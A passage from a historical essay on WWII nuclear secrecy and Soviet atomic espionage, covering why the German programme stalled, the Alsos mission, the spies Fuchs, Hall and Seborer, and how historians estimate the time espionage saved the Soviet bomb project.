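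That may be slightly too strong. In early 1941 an American manufacturer also told Szilard that boron-free graphite would take more research than it wanted to do. A year later the government gave the work its highest priority, and the same company delivered the graphite Fermi needed. Nobody in Germany pushed that hard. In 1947 a former Siemens manager wrote to Heisenberg that the firm could have supplied purer graphite for scientific purposes if anybody had asked. Park and colleagues suspect that he was thinking of a heat treatment that removes other impurities but leaves the boron. Even if the manager was right, he was describing graphite for scientific purposes, and a reactor needed hundreds of tons.

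Other countries' experience also counts against the idea that one more paper would have settled the matter. According to Reed, a French team tested graphite in late 1939 and was discouraged. The British also ruled it out. Ord adds that Soviet physicists correctly worked out how good a moderator graphite was and published the result in the *Physical Review* in 1940, but that nobody who needed it seems to have noticed. A paper by Fermi would have attracted more readers, however.

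Publication would probably have kept German work on graphite going for longer, and might have prompted someone to look for purer coke. But it seems unlikely to have produced a reactor before the army lost interest in early 1942. The Americans had Fermi's figure from the start, yet in February 1941 Szilard still thought other moderators more promising, and their first reactor ran only in December 1942. MIRI's *New report* (2015), an AI safety institute's summary of Katja Grace's study of Szilard, similarly concludes that his secrecy efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but may not have made much difference because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

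### Other reasons Germany fell behind

The most important of those reasons was probably the decision not to build at industrial scale. In December 1941, with the German advance stalled outside Moscow, the army told the institutes that it could justify uranium research only if a use was certain in the foreseeable future. It then returned most of the work to civilian control. In June 1942 Heisenberg told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that Germany could not produce a bomb because it had no way to enrich uranium on a large scale. Speer approved little beyond some construction, including a reactor bunker in Berlin.

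Secrecy might have mattered more here than it did for graphite. Roosevelt had approved the full American project three months earlier, and Speer might have decided differently if he had known. But Ord counts about three years between the American government's full commitment and its first working bombs. At that pace, a German project approved in June 1942 would have finished around the middle of 1945, just after Germany surrendered. Detailed American results could have sped up the work, but Germany was also much shorter of materials than the United States.

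German physicists also chose a poor layout for their reactors. They mostly arranged uranium and moderator in layers, whereas Szilard had realised in July 1939 that lumps of uranium spaced through the moderator would work better. Heisenberg's group used this arrangement only in its last experiment, in early 1945. The Soviet programme suggests that a small hint would have helped them. According to Ord, Soviet physicists had considered only uniform mixtures, which could not work without enriched uranium. In 1943 they learned from spies that the Americans and British were building reactors with natural uranium, and they found the better layout almost immediately. Szilard's withheld paper on reactors might have given the Germans a similar hint had it been published. On this evidence, layout is at least as good a case for secrecy as graphite, though it has received much less attention.

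Heavy water was a reasonable choice, but it was hard to get. German calculations showed that it would multiply neutrons about ten times as well as carbon for the same mass of uranium. When the war began, one Norwegian plant made small quantities, and the Germans took it over and expanded it. Between October 1942 and February 1944 the Allies targeted the plant and its stocks with three commando raids and an attack by 140 bombers, according to *Book Review Roundtable*, a set of reviews by Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues of Vince Houghton's history of American atomic intelligence. It is unclear whether enough heavy water ever reached Germany for a plutonium programme.

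The effect of this sabotage depended on the graphite decision, because a programme with good graphite would not have needed heavy water from Norway. The delay therefore can't be divided between the two causes. If secrecy helped to keep Germany on heavy water, it also made the raids more effective.

Germany had also driven out many of its best physicists, several of whom went to work on the Allied bomb. Those who remained belonged to competing groups. Kurt Diebner, an army physicist, ran one reactor team and Heisenberg another, and their superiors let them work separately until almost the end of the war. From 1943 Allied bombing forced laboratories out of Berlin, and in January 1945 Heisenberg's team had to abandon its Berlin bunker just as it was preparing its largest reactor. These problems had nothing to do with American secrecy, and they would probably have kept Germany well behind even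 if the Americans had published everything.

### Japan

The case that secrecy slowed Japan is weaker still. Ord puts the Japanese effort at about 100 researchers and counts the supply of uranium as a serious constraint. Japan could not have got uranium, or the factories to enrich it, from reading American papers.

Japanese physicists also doubted that any country could finish a bomb during the war. Secrecy may have helped to preserve this belief, since solid news of the American plants would have contradicted it. The Japanese may have had some news, though. A reader of Wellerstein's blog told him about a Japanese documentary on what Japan knew in the summer of 1945. According to the documentary, Japanese intelligence had noticed the odd behaviour of the American air group that later dropped the bombs, but had concluded that the United States was not enriching uranium. This evidence is thin,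 and Wellerstein, though interested, wanted to see the original sources.

### What the Germans knew

After Germany's defeat, the British held ten of its nuclear scientists for six months at Farm Hall, a country house, and secretly recorded their conversations. When the scientists first heard about Hiroshima, they did not believe it. Heisenberg suggested that "some dilettante in America" had bluffed the authorities. Otto Hahn, the co-discoverer of fission, told his colleagues that if the Americans had a uranium bomb, "you're all second raters". After hearing the official announcement on the BBC, they accepted it and worked out fairly quickly how the bomb probably functioned, though they were surprisingly confused about some points.

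Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, warns against reading too much into these recordings. The German originals have apparently disappeared, leaving only an English translation. The scientists may have suspected that someone was listening, and they had reputations to protect. Some of them also said very little. Diebner, who was closer to the army than Heisenberg, barely spoke in the discussion of Hiroshima, so we can't infer from his silence what he knew.

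Still, the conversations contain a few pieces of intelligence. Heisenberg recalled that an informant in Switzerland had told him the Americans had built a new heavy water plant. This was true but would have been misleading, since the Americans made nearly all their plutonium in graphite reactors. He also said that in 1944 an official had asked him about a rumour that the Americans were threatening to drop a uranium bomb on Dresden. In one version of the story he replied that such a bomb was impossible, and in another that it was "absolutely possible".

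The best evidence of what German intelligence did not know is a list of questions it radioed to an agent in the United States in early 1945, without realising that the FBI controlled his station. It asked where the Americans made heavy water and how their laboratories protected people from neutrons, but it did not ask about enrichment. By then the large reactors at Hanford were running. Wellerstein thinks the questions came from somebody who wanted help with a reactor and knew almost nothing about the American project.

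Groves had also tried to mislead the Germans. His biographer Stan Norris, commenting on Wellerstein's article, describes how the Americans caught several German agents in 1944 and used them to send a false report to Berlin. Security officers wanted the report to deny that any atomic work was going on. Groves preferred to describe a small effort by unimportant people at a few universities, which he thought more believable. Nobody seems to know whether the report had any effect.

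Germany's failure to build a bomb is weak evidence that it never learned of the Manhattan Project, as Wellerstein points out. German intelligence might have learned of the project and not believed it, or believed it and not told the scientists. Records can also be missing, and Heisenberg said that he had burned his letters from Switzerland. Leaks can go unnoticed at the time, too. In 1944 American officials saw no sign of spies at Los Alamos, although several were working there.

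The evidence on Germany is better than most, because the Allies captured the programme's papers and questioned its scientists. Samuel Goudsmit, the physicist who led that investigation, concluded that the Germans had been ignorant of Allied work. Their surprise at Farm Hall is also stronger evidence of this than a lack of records showing that they knew. So the secret probably did hold, at least from the leading scientists. Security may not be the only reason, since the Germans hardly looked. They assumed that they were ahead, and expected the Allies to want their reactor research after the war. At Farm Hall in 1945, Hahn remarked on the silence of the journals, from which Flerov had drawn the right conclusion three years earlier.

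### A race against a rival that had stopped

The Americans knew about as little of the German programme. They began the Manhattan Project largely because they feared Germany would get the bomb first, but the German army had already given up on building one by the time Groves took charge in September 1942. Ord finds it surprising how little the Americans and British spied on Germany, especially as they put so much effort into attacking its heavy water supply.

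Houghton's history credits Groves with an intelligence success against Germany because he brought the work under one authority, but the reviewers in the roundtable are not convinced. Timothy McDonnell argues that the Americans could be confident Germany was not building a bomb only after they had invaded and could reach its scientists and laboratories. Joshua Rovner adds that Groves and other officials repeatedly played down signs that Germany had no significant programme. He thinks this was understandable, since a false alarm would do far less harm than missing a real German bomb. But better spying might therefore not have changed much, because officials would have needed overwhelming evidence before they relaxed.

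They got that evidence from the Alsos mission, a joint team of soldiers and scientists that Groves helped set up in 1943. It followed the Allied armies, seized papers and laboratories, and questioned scientists. On its first trip, to Italy, it established that Italian scientists had done no work on nuclear explosives. In August 1944 it entered Paris just behind the first French tanks and found Joliot-Curie at his laboratory, where he named the leading figures in the German programme. In late November it reached Strasbourg and searched the office of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a close colleague of Heisenberg's. His letters and files listed the addresses of many of the programme's institutes and named its head.

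In March 1945 the mission found Bothe in Heidelberg, and he told its members where the remaining groups were. On 23 April they captured Heisenberg's last reactor, in a cave at Haigerloch in southern Germany. They took it apart the next day and blew up the cave. The reactor had never sustained a chain reaction, and later tests on surviving uranium agree with this, according to Wallenius (2015) in *Forensic investigation of uranium from German nuclear projects from the 1940s*. *Uranium from German Nuclear Power Projects of the 1940s*, the study itself, dated the material to between 1940 and 1943 and found no more plutonium in it than occurs naturally.

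The Germans heard almost nothing about an American project and wrongly assumed that they were ahead. The Americans also heard little about a German one, but they mistakenly feared that they were behind. Some people who worry about an AI race now cite the American mistake as a warning.

It is less clear that correcting the mistake earlier would have stopped the Manhattan Project. Work continued after Alsos showed how far behind the Germans were, and Jackson and colleagues describe how the Soviet Union replaced Germany as the main reason for the project. But by then the Americans had spent most of the money. The same news in 1942, before they had built the plants, might have had more effect.

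Once Alsos members knew that Germany was not ahead, they worked mainly to keep German scientists, equipment and uranium away from the Soviet Union. At one point they raced ahead of French troops to seize German laboratories, because Joliot-Curie had communist sympathies and might have passed on what the French found. Soviet intelligence was already getting far more valuable information from Los Alamos.

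## What Soviet spies delivered and how it was used

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, citing historians of Soviet intelligence, reports that Soviet spies sent Moscow about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project. The spies worked for two rival services, the KGB (which went by other names during the war) and the GRU, Soviet military intelligence. Historians now know a fair amount about who the spies were and what they sent, but it is harder to tell how much of the material was new to Soviet physicists and how they used it.

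### Where the evidence comes from

The Venona decrypts are hard to dispute, because Soviet officers wrote the cables for their own superiors and did not expect anyone else to read them. The American government released them in 1995. They show what the KGB's American stations reported, but many have gaps, and the codebreakers could not match every cover name to a person. A June 1943 cable on uranium, published by the NSA (the American codebreaking agency), mentions a source called Quantum, whom the codebreakers never identified. OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project (1940-1945)*, a US Department of Energy overview, says that Quantum supplied information on gaseous diffusion, an enrichment method that passes uranium as a gas through fine membranes. He was probably Boris Podolsky, a theoretical physicist. The historian John Earl Haynes, in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's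 *John Earl Haynes’s Interview* (2017), says that Podolsky went to the Soviet embassy in 1943 and handed over a memorandum on gaseous diffusion.

Alexander Vassiliev, a former KGB officer, made more than a thousand pages of notes from KGB files, and the notes became public in 2009. They cover matters that Venona missed, including what headquarters thought of its agents. But they are one man's extracts from closed files, so outside historians cannot check them. Neither Venona nor the notebooks reveal much about the GRU. According to Haynes, the KGB spent years trying to recruit an American chemist, Clarence Hiskey, without knowing that the GRU already had him, so we can't expect the KGB's files to identify every GRU agent.

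Starting in 1992, Russian journals and archives released documents from the Soviet bomb project, including assessments by Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who led it. His assessments are the most useful for judging what the spies achieved because they record his reactions to particular reports, while cables and KGB notes can usually show only that information reached Moscow.

But the Russian intelligence services had a stake in what was disclosed. In the last years of the Soviet Union, the KGB began claiming much of the credit for the bomb, and its retired officers made the same claim in their memoirs. Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* describes the bitter dispute that followed between the services and the scientists. It was partly about national pride, since it raised the question of whether Russia could keep up with the West only by stealing or borrowing from it.

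Soviet scientists were biased towards understating the spies' help, and the intelligence services towards overstating it. Mark Kramer, a Cold War scholar at Harvard, thinks the spies helped the scientists much more than they were willing to acknowledge (quoted in The Moscow Times, *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project*). *The role of intelligence in the creation of the first samples* (Zhang, 2023) rejects both extremes. An intelligence service can exaggerate its role without forging anything, by releasing its best reports and withholding those that physicists ignored or that told them nothing new.

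Confessions are useful for details such as dates and meetings, but spies leave things out. Klaus Fuchs told the FBI that he had not passed on one important idea about the hydrogen bomb, but Soviet documents later showed that he had. John Cairncross, whom most historians consider the first source on the British bomb project, denied in 1993 that he had ever passed on information about it.

### What arrived, and from whom

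| Date | What reached Moscow | Likely source | What Soviet physicists already knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1941 | Summary of the MAUD finding that a uranium bomb was feasible | Cairncross, perhaps also Donald Maclean | The basic theory of chain reactions; they assumed a bomb was far off |
| By March 1943 | That reactors could run on natural uranium; hints of the plutonium route | Uncertain, mostly sources in Britain | They had considered only uniform mixtures, which need enriched uranium, and had overlooked the published letter on neptunium |
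| 1944 | Research on gaseous diffusion and designs for an Oak Ridge plant | Fuchs and Russell McNutt | The outline of the method, from earlier British reports |
| 1945 | Data on reactor work in Canada and a tiny sample of uranium-235 | Alan Nunn May | That such reactors were possible, from the 1943 reports |
| 1945 | The implosion design for a plutonium bomb | Fuchs and Theodore Hall, with some help from David Greenglass | Apparently only the gun method |
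| 1945–48 | Early American ideas for a hydrogen bomb | Fuchs for the 1947 and 1948 reports | At least one physicist had suggested using an atomic bomb to start fusion |

Cairncross was private secretary to Lord Hankey, a British minister who saw the uranium committee's papers. According to Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, Soviet experts had assumed before these reports arrived that nobody could develop a fission weapon in the foreseeable future. The KGB soon received partial confirmation by accident. A communist doctor in New York passed on gossip that the chemist Harold Urey was about to visit London to discuss an enormously powerful explosive, and Cairncross separately reported that Urey was coming. Even so, the Soviet government did not order uranium research to resume until September 1942.

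Fuchs was by far the most valuable source. He offered his services in late 1941 while working on the British project, moved to New York two years later to work on gaseous diffusion, and then joined the theoretical division at Los Alamos. The KGB lost contact with him for several months in 1944 because he had moved without being able to tell his courier. In *The Story of Oscar Seborer, Atomic Spy*, the Los Alamos historian Carr (2020) judges that Fuchs knew as much about the implosion bomb as anyone, since he had played a major part in developing it.

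Hall, who had graduated from Harvard at 18, was a junior physicist on the plutonium bomb. On leave in New York in autumn 1944, he tried to contact Soviet intelligence and had some trouble finding anyone. Greenglass was an Army machinist who made models of parts for the implosion device. He understood much less than the physicists, but he could pass on a sample of one component.

Nunn May, a British physicist on the reactor project in Canada, visited the Chicago laboratory several times in 1944 and began passing on what he had learned in February 1945. He also supplied 162 micrograms of uranium-235, useful only for measurements. OSTI lists his colleague Bruno Pontecorvo as a spy too. Pontecorvo defected to the Soviet Union in 1950 but always denied spying, and the Soviet government never said he had.

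George Koval was born in America to communist parents who took him to the Soviet Union in the early 1930s. He earned an engineering degree in Moscow, and the GRU sent him back to the United States as a spy. The Army drafted him, gave him further engineering training without knowing about the degree, and assigned him to radiation safety at Oak Ridge and later at a site in Ohio. These jobs gave him good access, but little reliable information has come out about what he sent, and Haynes is unsure how much of the story to believe.

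Historians identified the fourth known Los Alamos spy, an Army technician named Oscar Seborer, only in 2019. Klehr and Haynes (2019), in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, matched a 1947 KGB message in Vassiliev's notebooks with FBI files. The message described a Los Alamos source called Godsend, who belonged to a group that included his two brothers. The FBI files record that a lawyer named Isidore Needleman told an FBI informant in the American Communist Party that Seborer "handed over to them the formula for the 'A' bomb".

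The identification seems solid, but Seborer's importance is much less clear. A bomb has no formula, so Needleman may not have understood what he was passing on. According to the KGB message, the group had done hardly any espionage. Klehr and Haynes think Seborer may have given more to the GRU before the KGB took him over, and point out that he received a Soviet medal in 1964. After *The New York Times* suggested he probably knew more than the other three spies, Carr checked the laboratory's records and disagreed. Seborer worked on firing circuits and had only a limited view of the rest of the project.

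### The spy who probably never existed

In 1991 Vladimir Chikov, a serving KGB officer, described an atomic spy called Perseus as a senior physicist who had joined the American project at its start, worked with Fermi in Chicago, and then moved to Los Alamos. Chikov said the spy was still alive and unknown to the Americans. Researchers looked for Perseus for years. Klehr and Haynes conclude that Soviet and then Russian intelligence invented him to protect Hall, whom nobody had yet publicly exposed. Parts of the story came from Hall's life, but other parts seemed to rule him out, such as the work in Chicago, where Hall had never worked.

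No spy in the Venona cables has the cover name Perseus. *Perseus (spy)*, an encyclopedia article, suggests that somebody may have invented the name from another cover name, "Pers". OSTI nevertheless lists Perseus as a real source on the fringes of the project who turned down a job at Los Alamos for family reasons. This sounds a lot like McNutt, a New York engineer who helped design an enrichment plant at Oak Ridge. The KGB wanted him to move there, but he had children and had put money into a summer resort, and he refused. A minor spy may therefore have been behind the name, but there is no good evidence that it referred to a senior physicist.

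### Kurchatov reads the reports

When Kurchatov began reading stolen documents, the Soviet project amounted to very little. A February 1943 progress report to Vyacheslav Molotov, Stalin's deputy, records that Kurchatov had a new laboratory in Kazan and that an enrichment device due by 1 January existed only as a draft design (Wilson Center archive, 1943).

In March he assessed a batch of reports, mostly on British work, in two letters to Mikhail Pervukhin, a deputy premier. In an essay reposted by Libmonster, the bomb designers Yuli Khariton and Yuri Smirnov write that the letters were handwritten, with no copies, and that one was 14 pages long and the other eight.

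The letter of 7 March began with enrichment. The British had decided that gaseous diffusion was the best method, which surprised Kurchatov because Soviet scientists had expected centrifuges to do better. He added diffusion to the Soviet programme without dropping centrifuges.

Kurchatov then turned to reactors. The British reports indicated that natural uranium could sustain a chain reaction in heavy water, whereas Soviet calculations had suggested that it could not. He could not repeat the experiment, because the Soviet Union had almost no heavy water. He wanted his theorists to recheck their calculations and the spies to find out more.

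Kurchatov also considered whether the British had made up the reports to mislead Soviet scientists, and decided they were probably genuine. He found some of the conclusions doubtful or poorly supported, but attributed this to the British scientists rather than the spies.

The letter of 22 March was about plutonium. Kurchatov had noticed brief remarks in the intelligence reports that the material produced in a reactor might replace uranium-235 in a bomb. Working mostly from American papers published in 1940, including the neptunium letter that Soviet physicists had overlooked, he worked out that element 94, now called plutonium, might be a suitable explosive. He had no working cyclotron to make the element, so he listed the properties he needed to know and asked for intelligence from the American laboratories that might be studying them.

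Kurchatov had some reason to flatter the intelligence services, since he depended on them for more material and on the government for money. But in his letters he identified specific points on which the reports contradicted Soviet expectations, and he had no obvious reason to invent these. The letters are good evidence that the spies changed the direction of the work in 1943.

The spies' reports did much less to change the size of the Soviet project. In September 1944 Kurchatov complained to Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, about the contrast between the huge effort abroad and the "completely unsatisfactory" state of work at home. According to the Wilson Center's introduction to the letter, Soviet leaders had still not given the project the support he wanted. Kurchatov had known for a year and a half which routes looked promising, but he lacked the uranium and industry to follow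 them.

### Few readers and many checks

Very few people saw the stolen documents, and everyone else had to work without them. Kurchatov could show them to the deputies who ran particular parts of the project if Pervukhin gave permission, and he needed to because he could not judge the metallurgy or the chemical engineering himself.

These restrictions protected the spies, but they also kept useful facts from Soviet scientists. Goncharov's *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* gives an example from early work on the hydrogen bomb, which gets part of its energy from fusing light nuclei. In March 1949 Khariton asked Beria to let two theorists, Igor Tamm and Alexander Kompaneets, see stolen measurements of one fusion reaction. Officials refused because this would show the documents to "extra" people, but they agreed to send the numbers without saying where they came from. The numbers arrived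 on 27 April, after the *Physical Review* had published similar ones on 15 April.

The Soviet Union had held some data on this reaction since 1945. Meanwhile, Vitaly Ginzburg, a member of Tamm's group, had been using a guess at its likelihood that was dozens of times too low. Once he had the right figure, the fuel he had proposed looked much more promising.

The few people who read the documents had to decide whether to believe them, and this decision was especially important for the implosion design. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, the project's leaders had reason to think they would be executed if their first test failed.

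Fuchs and Hall each supplied the design without knowing about the other, which helped the Soviets trust it. A lone spy might have exaggerated what he knew, or worked for the FBI. Haynes calls the combination of a senior scientist, a junior scientist and a machinist ideal. Agreement between the three showed that the design came from Los Alamos, but not that the physics was right, since they were all reporting on the same laboratory's work. The American test and the bombing of Nagasaki confirmed that the design worked.

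In November 1945 Beria also sent a physicist, Yakov Terletskii, to question Niels Bohr in Copenhagen. Kurchatov (1945) reported in *Kurchatov's Evaluation of Niels Bohr's Questioning* that Bohr's reply about American enrichment methods completely satisfied Isaak Kikoin, the physicist who had posed the question, and that another remark needed theoretical analysis. Bohr also told Terletskii that he thought a bomb made of some new substance was "unreal", but according to Goncharov this did not persuade the project's leaders to dismiss reports of an American superbomb.

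Soviet scientists also repeated measurements and calculations themselves. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* summarises the historian Michael Gordin's account of how they laboriously checked, rechecked and adapted the stolen data. Using the data therefore still took a lot of work, which makes it harder to estimate how much time the spies saved.

### Why they spied, and how Fuchs was caught

Most of the atomic spies were communists who volunteered. Greenglass later said he had been "young, stupid, and immature, but I was a good Communist". Fuchs had joined the German Communist Party because he thought the social democrats had failed to oppose Hitler effectively. In his confession he wrote that as an activist he had learned to put party discipline above his own conscience. He also wrote that he had kept one part of his mind for his friends and another for spying on them.

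Hall was a communist too, but he also gave the balance of power as a reason for spying. In 1944 he told a Soviet contact that the Soviet Union needed to keep up with progress on the bomb so that it would not face "blackmail" at a peace conference. More than fifty years later he said he might have helped to prevent an atomic war, such as an American attack on China. Vassiliev's notebooks record the 1944 explanation, so Hall did not simply make up a respectable motive after his exposure. He did later play down his spying, saying he had meant only to tell the Soviets that the project existed, although in 1944 he had wanted them to follow its progress.

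Many of the spies had help from friends or relatives. Fuchs's sister helped him meet his courier, and Hall's college roommate collected material from him. Greenglass joined through his wife, Ruth, and his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, who ran a spy ring of engineers. Seborer worked with his brothers. These ties made spying easier and probably harder to stop.

Money was seldom the main reason for spying, since a spy risked decades in prison or execution. Fuchs did accept some from the KGB, but he said he took it to prove his loyalty, because he had heard that the KGB used payments to bind its agents morally. We should be a little careful with his explanations, which tended to suit his audience. He told the British that he had lost his faith in the party, but years later, in Moscow, he told KGB officers that bourgeois ideas had misled him and that he had since corrected himself.

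Venona led to Fuchs's arrest. The decrypted cables described a scientist who had worked first in New York and then at Los Alamos, and very few people fitted that description. By 1949 Fuchs was back in Britain, at the atomic research centre at Harwell. The British could not use the cables in court without revealing that they had read them, so they needed a confession. James Skardon, an investigator from MI5 (the British security service), told Fuchs he was certain that Fuchs was guilty, without saying why, and let him think he might keep his job if he confessed. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, after several interviews.

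Fuchs did not know his American courier's real name, but he described him well enough for the FBI to find Harry Gold, a chemist it already suspected of industrial espionage. Gold had also collected material from Greenglass on one of his trips to New Mexico, because the KGB had nobody else to send. Using the same courier for both sources broke a basic rule of espionage and led the FBI to Greenglass and then to Rosenberg. Hall, whom the cables also exposed, refused to admit anything, and the American authorities let him go.

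### The hydrogen bomb

Scientists at Los Alamos had begun thinking about a hydrogen bomb during the war. Edward Teller favoured a design, later called the Classical Super, that would have used an atomic bomb to set off fusion in a large quantity of heavy hydrogen, but it did not work. In early 1951 Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a very different design that worked, and the Americans tested it in November 1952. Fuchs had left Los Alamos in 1946, so he could have passed on only the earlier ideas.

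American physicists argued about how much those ideas had helped the Soviets. In May 1952 Hans Bethe, Fuchs's former superior at Los Alamos, wrote that if the Soviets had relied on Fuchs's information, "it must have led to the same failure". Teller replied that the Soviets might have developed a better design from the early ones. He also worried that Fuchs had told them about radiation implosion, which uses an atomic bomb's radiation to compress other material and later became central to the successful design.

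German Goncharov, who had worked at the main Soviet weapons laboratory since the 1950s, published an account in 1996 based largely on a presidential archive closed to foreign scholars. According to Holloway's summary, the account mostly supports Bethe. Soviet scientists worked on their version of the Classical Super, which they called the Tube, until early 1954 without getting a practical bomb. Teller was right that Fuchs had passed on radiation implosion, but the Soviet scientists did not see what it was good for, and neither did Teller until 1951.

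The stolen information had more effect on Soviet leaders than on the physics. According to Goncharov, Fuchs met his KGB contact, Aleksandr Feklisov, in London in September 1947 and explained the superbomb to him aloud. Feklisov was not a physicist and could reproduce the details only very roughly. In March 1948 Fuchs handed over documents instead. Within six weeks a translation had reached Stalin, Molotov and Beria, who took it to mean the Americans might be far ahead. In June 1948 the government made the hydrogen bomb an official project and gave the Physics Institute 48 hours to set up a new theoretical group under Tamm.

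Tamm's group had no access to the stolen documents, and its job was to check other theorists' calculations for the Tube. Within a few months, one of its members, Andrei Sakharov, thought of an alternative, the Layer Cake. It resembled another of Teller's ideas, but Goncharov finds that Sakharov reached it independently. The Soviets tested it in August 1953, with a yield of 400 kilotons, about 20 times that of the Nagasaki bomb. Fuchs's unworkable design therefore contributed indirectly to a Soviet weapon, because it alarmed the government into setting up Tamm's group.

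Fuchs's information may also have delayed the Soviets, since they kept working on the Tube for years. But he was probably responsible for little of the delay, because a group under Yakov Zel'dovich had been studying a similar scheme since 1946, and the Americans spent years on the same mistake without being misled by spies.

In early 1954 Soviet designers found their own version of the Teller–Ulam design, and they tested it in November 1955. Some writers doubt that they did this alone. In a 1990 article reposted by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), Daniel Hirsch and William Mathews agreed with Bethe about Fuchs but suspected that the Soviets had learned from the fallout of the 1952 American test. Goncharov found that Soviet designers had learned nothing of interest from that test. In 2008 Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman blamed an unnamed spy at Los Alamos, a case that historians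 considered sketchy but worth investigating, according to Physics Today's *Did the Soviets steal the hydrogen bomb idea from the US?* (2008).

Wellerstein and Geist (2017), in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, argue that the Soviet Union did not steal the hydrogen bomb design as it had the atomic bomb design. The first known Soviet sketch of the new design, from January 1954, seems to show a Layer Cake with an atomic bomb placed beside it to compress it, which suggests that the design grew out of Sakharov's earlier work. Even after the design succeeded, Soviet scientists were unsure whether American bombs worked on the same principle. Wellerstein and Geist also point out that Sakharov later became a famous dissident, and that the KGB would probably have shown that his greatest invention was stolen if it could have.

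## How much time espionage saved the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Most people who have studied the question think it would have needed another one to three years without its spies, though one leading historian doubts that espionage saved any time. These estimates are mostly informed guesses. Some cover only the time saved by the stolen bomb design, while others cover the time saved by all intelligence.

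### The estimates and the reasons for them

*Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a report by the staff of the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, concluded that Fuchs, Pontecorvo, Nunn May and Greenglass had together advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. The staff argued mainly that the spies had let the Soviets skip the Americans' mistakes. For example, the United States had built three kinds of enrichment plant during the war but afterwards relied almost entirely on gaseous diffusion, the method Fuchs had worked on. The staff also thought that the American programme would probably have been at least 18 months further on if the Americans had known early in the war what the Soviets knew by the end of 1945. They didn't explain how they arrived at either estimate.

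Advice about enrichment can't have sped up the first Soviet test, because that bomb used plutonium. Holloway says in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018) that the Soviets had no highly enriched uranium until 1951. But the staff were estimating the progress of the whole programme, and help with enrichment could still have given the Soviets more bombs later.

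Their list of spies also had problems. They ranked Pontecorvo second in importance after Fuchs, while admitting that they could only speculate about whether he had spied during the war. They thought this made no difference because he had defected in September 1950 and could now tell the Soviets everything he knew, but his defection came a year too late to affect the first test. They also left out Hall, Koval and Seborer. Leaving out Hall looks the most serious omission, though his version of the implosion design may not have saved much time beyond what Fuchs's already had.

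According to Ord, Richard Rhodes, who wrote histories of the American and Soviet bombs, estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union about two years. His main reason is that the Soviets learned of the plutonium route in March 1943 instead of August 1945, when the Smyth Report came out. Those dates are 29 months apart, so the estimate assumes that Soviet physicists made good use of most of that time, even though they had few staff and hardly any uranium. Ord gives one to two years as the usual range.

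Holloway's estimate is a little higher. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes a passage from his history of the Soviet bomb in which he writes that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. He puts the date that early because Soviet physics was already strong. In 1941, for example, Khariton and a colleague calculated that a bomb would need only kilograms of uranium-235, a result much like the one that had started the British project. The German invasion prevented them from publishing it.

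Holloway also thinks the spies could have saved more time if Soviet leaders had acted on their reports. When the MAUD report reached Moscow in October 1941, the leaders did nothing, partly because Beria suspected a trap. According to a summary of Holloway's book by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), they were still in no hurry in the summer of 1945, although by then they knew a lot about the Manhattan Project. That May, Beria and Kurchatov had asked for only about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory.

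The historian Michael Gordin questions whether espionage helped the Soviets finish any sooner, because they had to put so much work into checking the stolen data. He does accept that they "surely saved much uncertainty". *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* responds that checking a design is normally easier than inventing one.

Fuchs's information about plutonium is another reason to think that espionage saved the Soviets some time. Holloway says that they first learned from him why plutonium would not work in a gun-type bomb. They had no plutonium of their own to test, so without his warning they might have discovered the problem only after their first reactor had been running for some time, and would then have started work on implosion several years late.

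Khariton, who led the design of the Soviet bomb, gave one of the highest estimates. At 89 he told Higgins, in *Cambridge man who led the Russian race for the bomb*, that the stolen plans "brought forward our explosion by two or three years". He also said that his team had to repeat all the American calculations to make sure the plans were not disinformation. So he agreed with Gordin about how much checking there was, but disagreed about how much time the plans saved despite it.

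Khariton had no wish to exaggerate the spies' role, so his estimate of the time they saved deserves some weight. In *The Khariton version*, he and Smirnov reject the claim that Soviet intelligence, and not Soviet physicists, was responsible for the first bomb. That position is consistent with his estimate, since a project can depend on its physicists and still finish sooner with help.

### What the Americans expected

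American forecasts seem to offer another way to measure the time saved. If informed people expected a Soviet bomb in 1953 and it arrived in 1949, spying may account for the difference. The table shows some of the forecasts collected by two historians, Gordin in *How Long Until Armageddon?* and Steury in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005).

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | When the Soviets would have a bomb |
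|---|---|---|
| Leo Szilard | October 1945 | In six years |
| Leslie Groves | November 1945 | In 15 to 20 years, if they worked in complete secrecy |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | In five years |
| CIA | October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| Arthur Compton | May 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, and possibly not before 1970 |
| British intelligence | July 1948 | By January 1951 |
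| CIA | July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |

The CIA repeated its last forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the test. Oppenheimer also wrote in 1948 that the Soviets would not have a bomb "for a long time to come". He called this a bad guess when it was read back to him in 1954.

These forecasts differ too much for all of them to measure the effect of espionage. The Soviets were about two years early by Szilard's forecast and at least 11 years early by Groves's. Kurchatov first aimed to have a bomb in 1947, so by the same method the Soviet spies would have delayed him by two years.

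A better version of the argument treats the dates forecast by the CIA and Groves as estimates of when the Soviets would have succeeded without spies. The CIA's analysts still believed in 1950 that the Soviets had gained nothing from spying on the Manhattan Project, and Groves seems not to have considered spying in his forecasts either. But this works only if the forecasters were right about everything else, and they were badly wrong about at least two other things.

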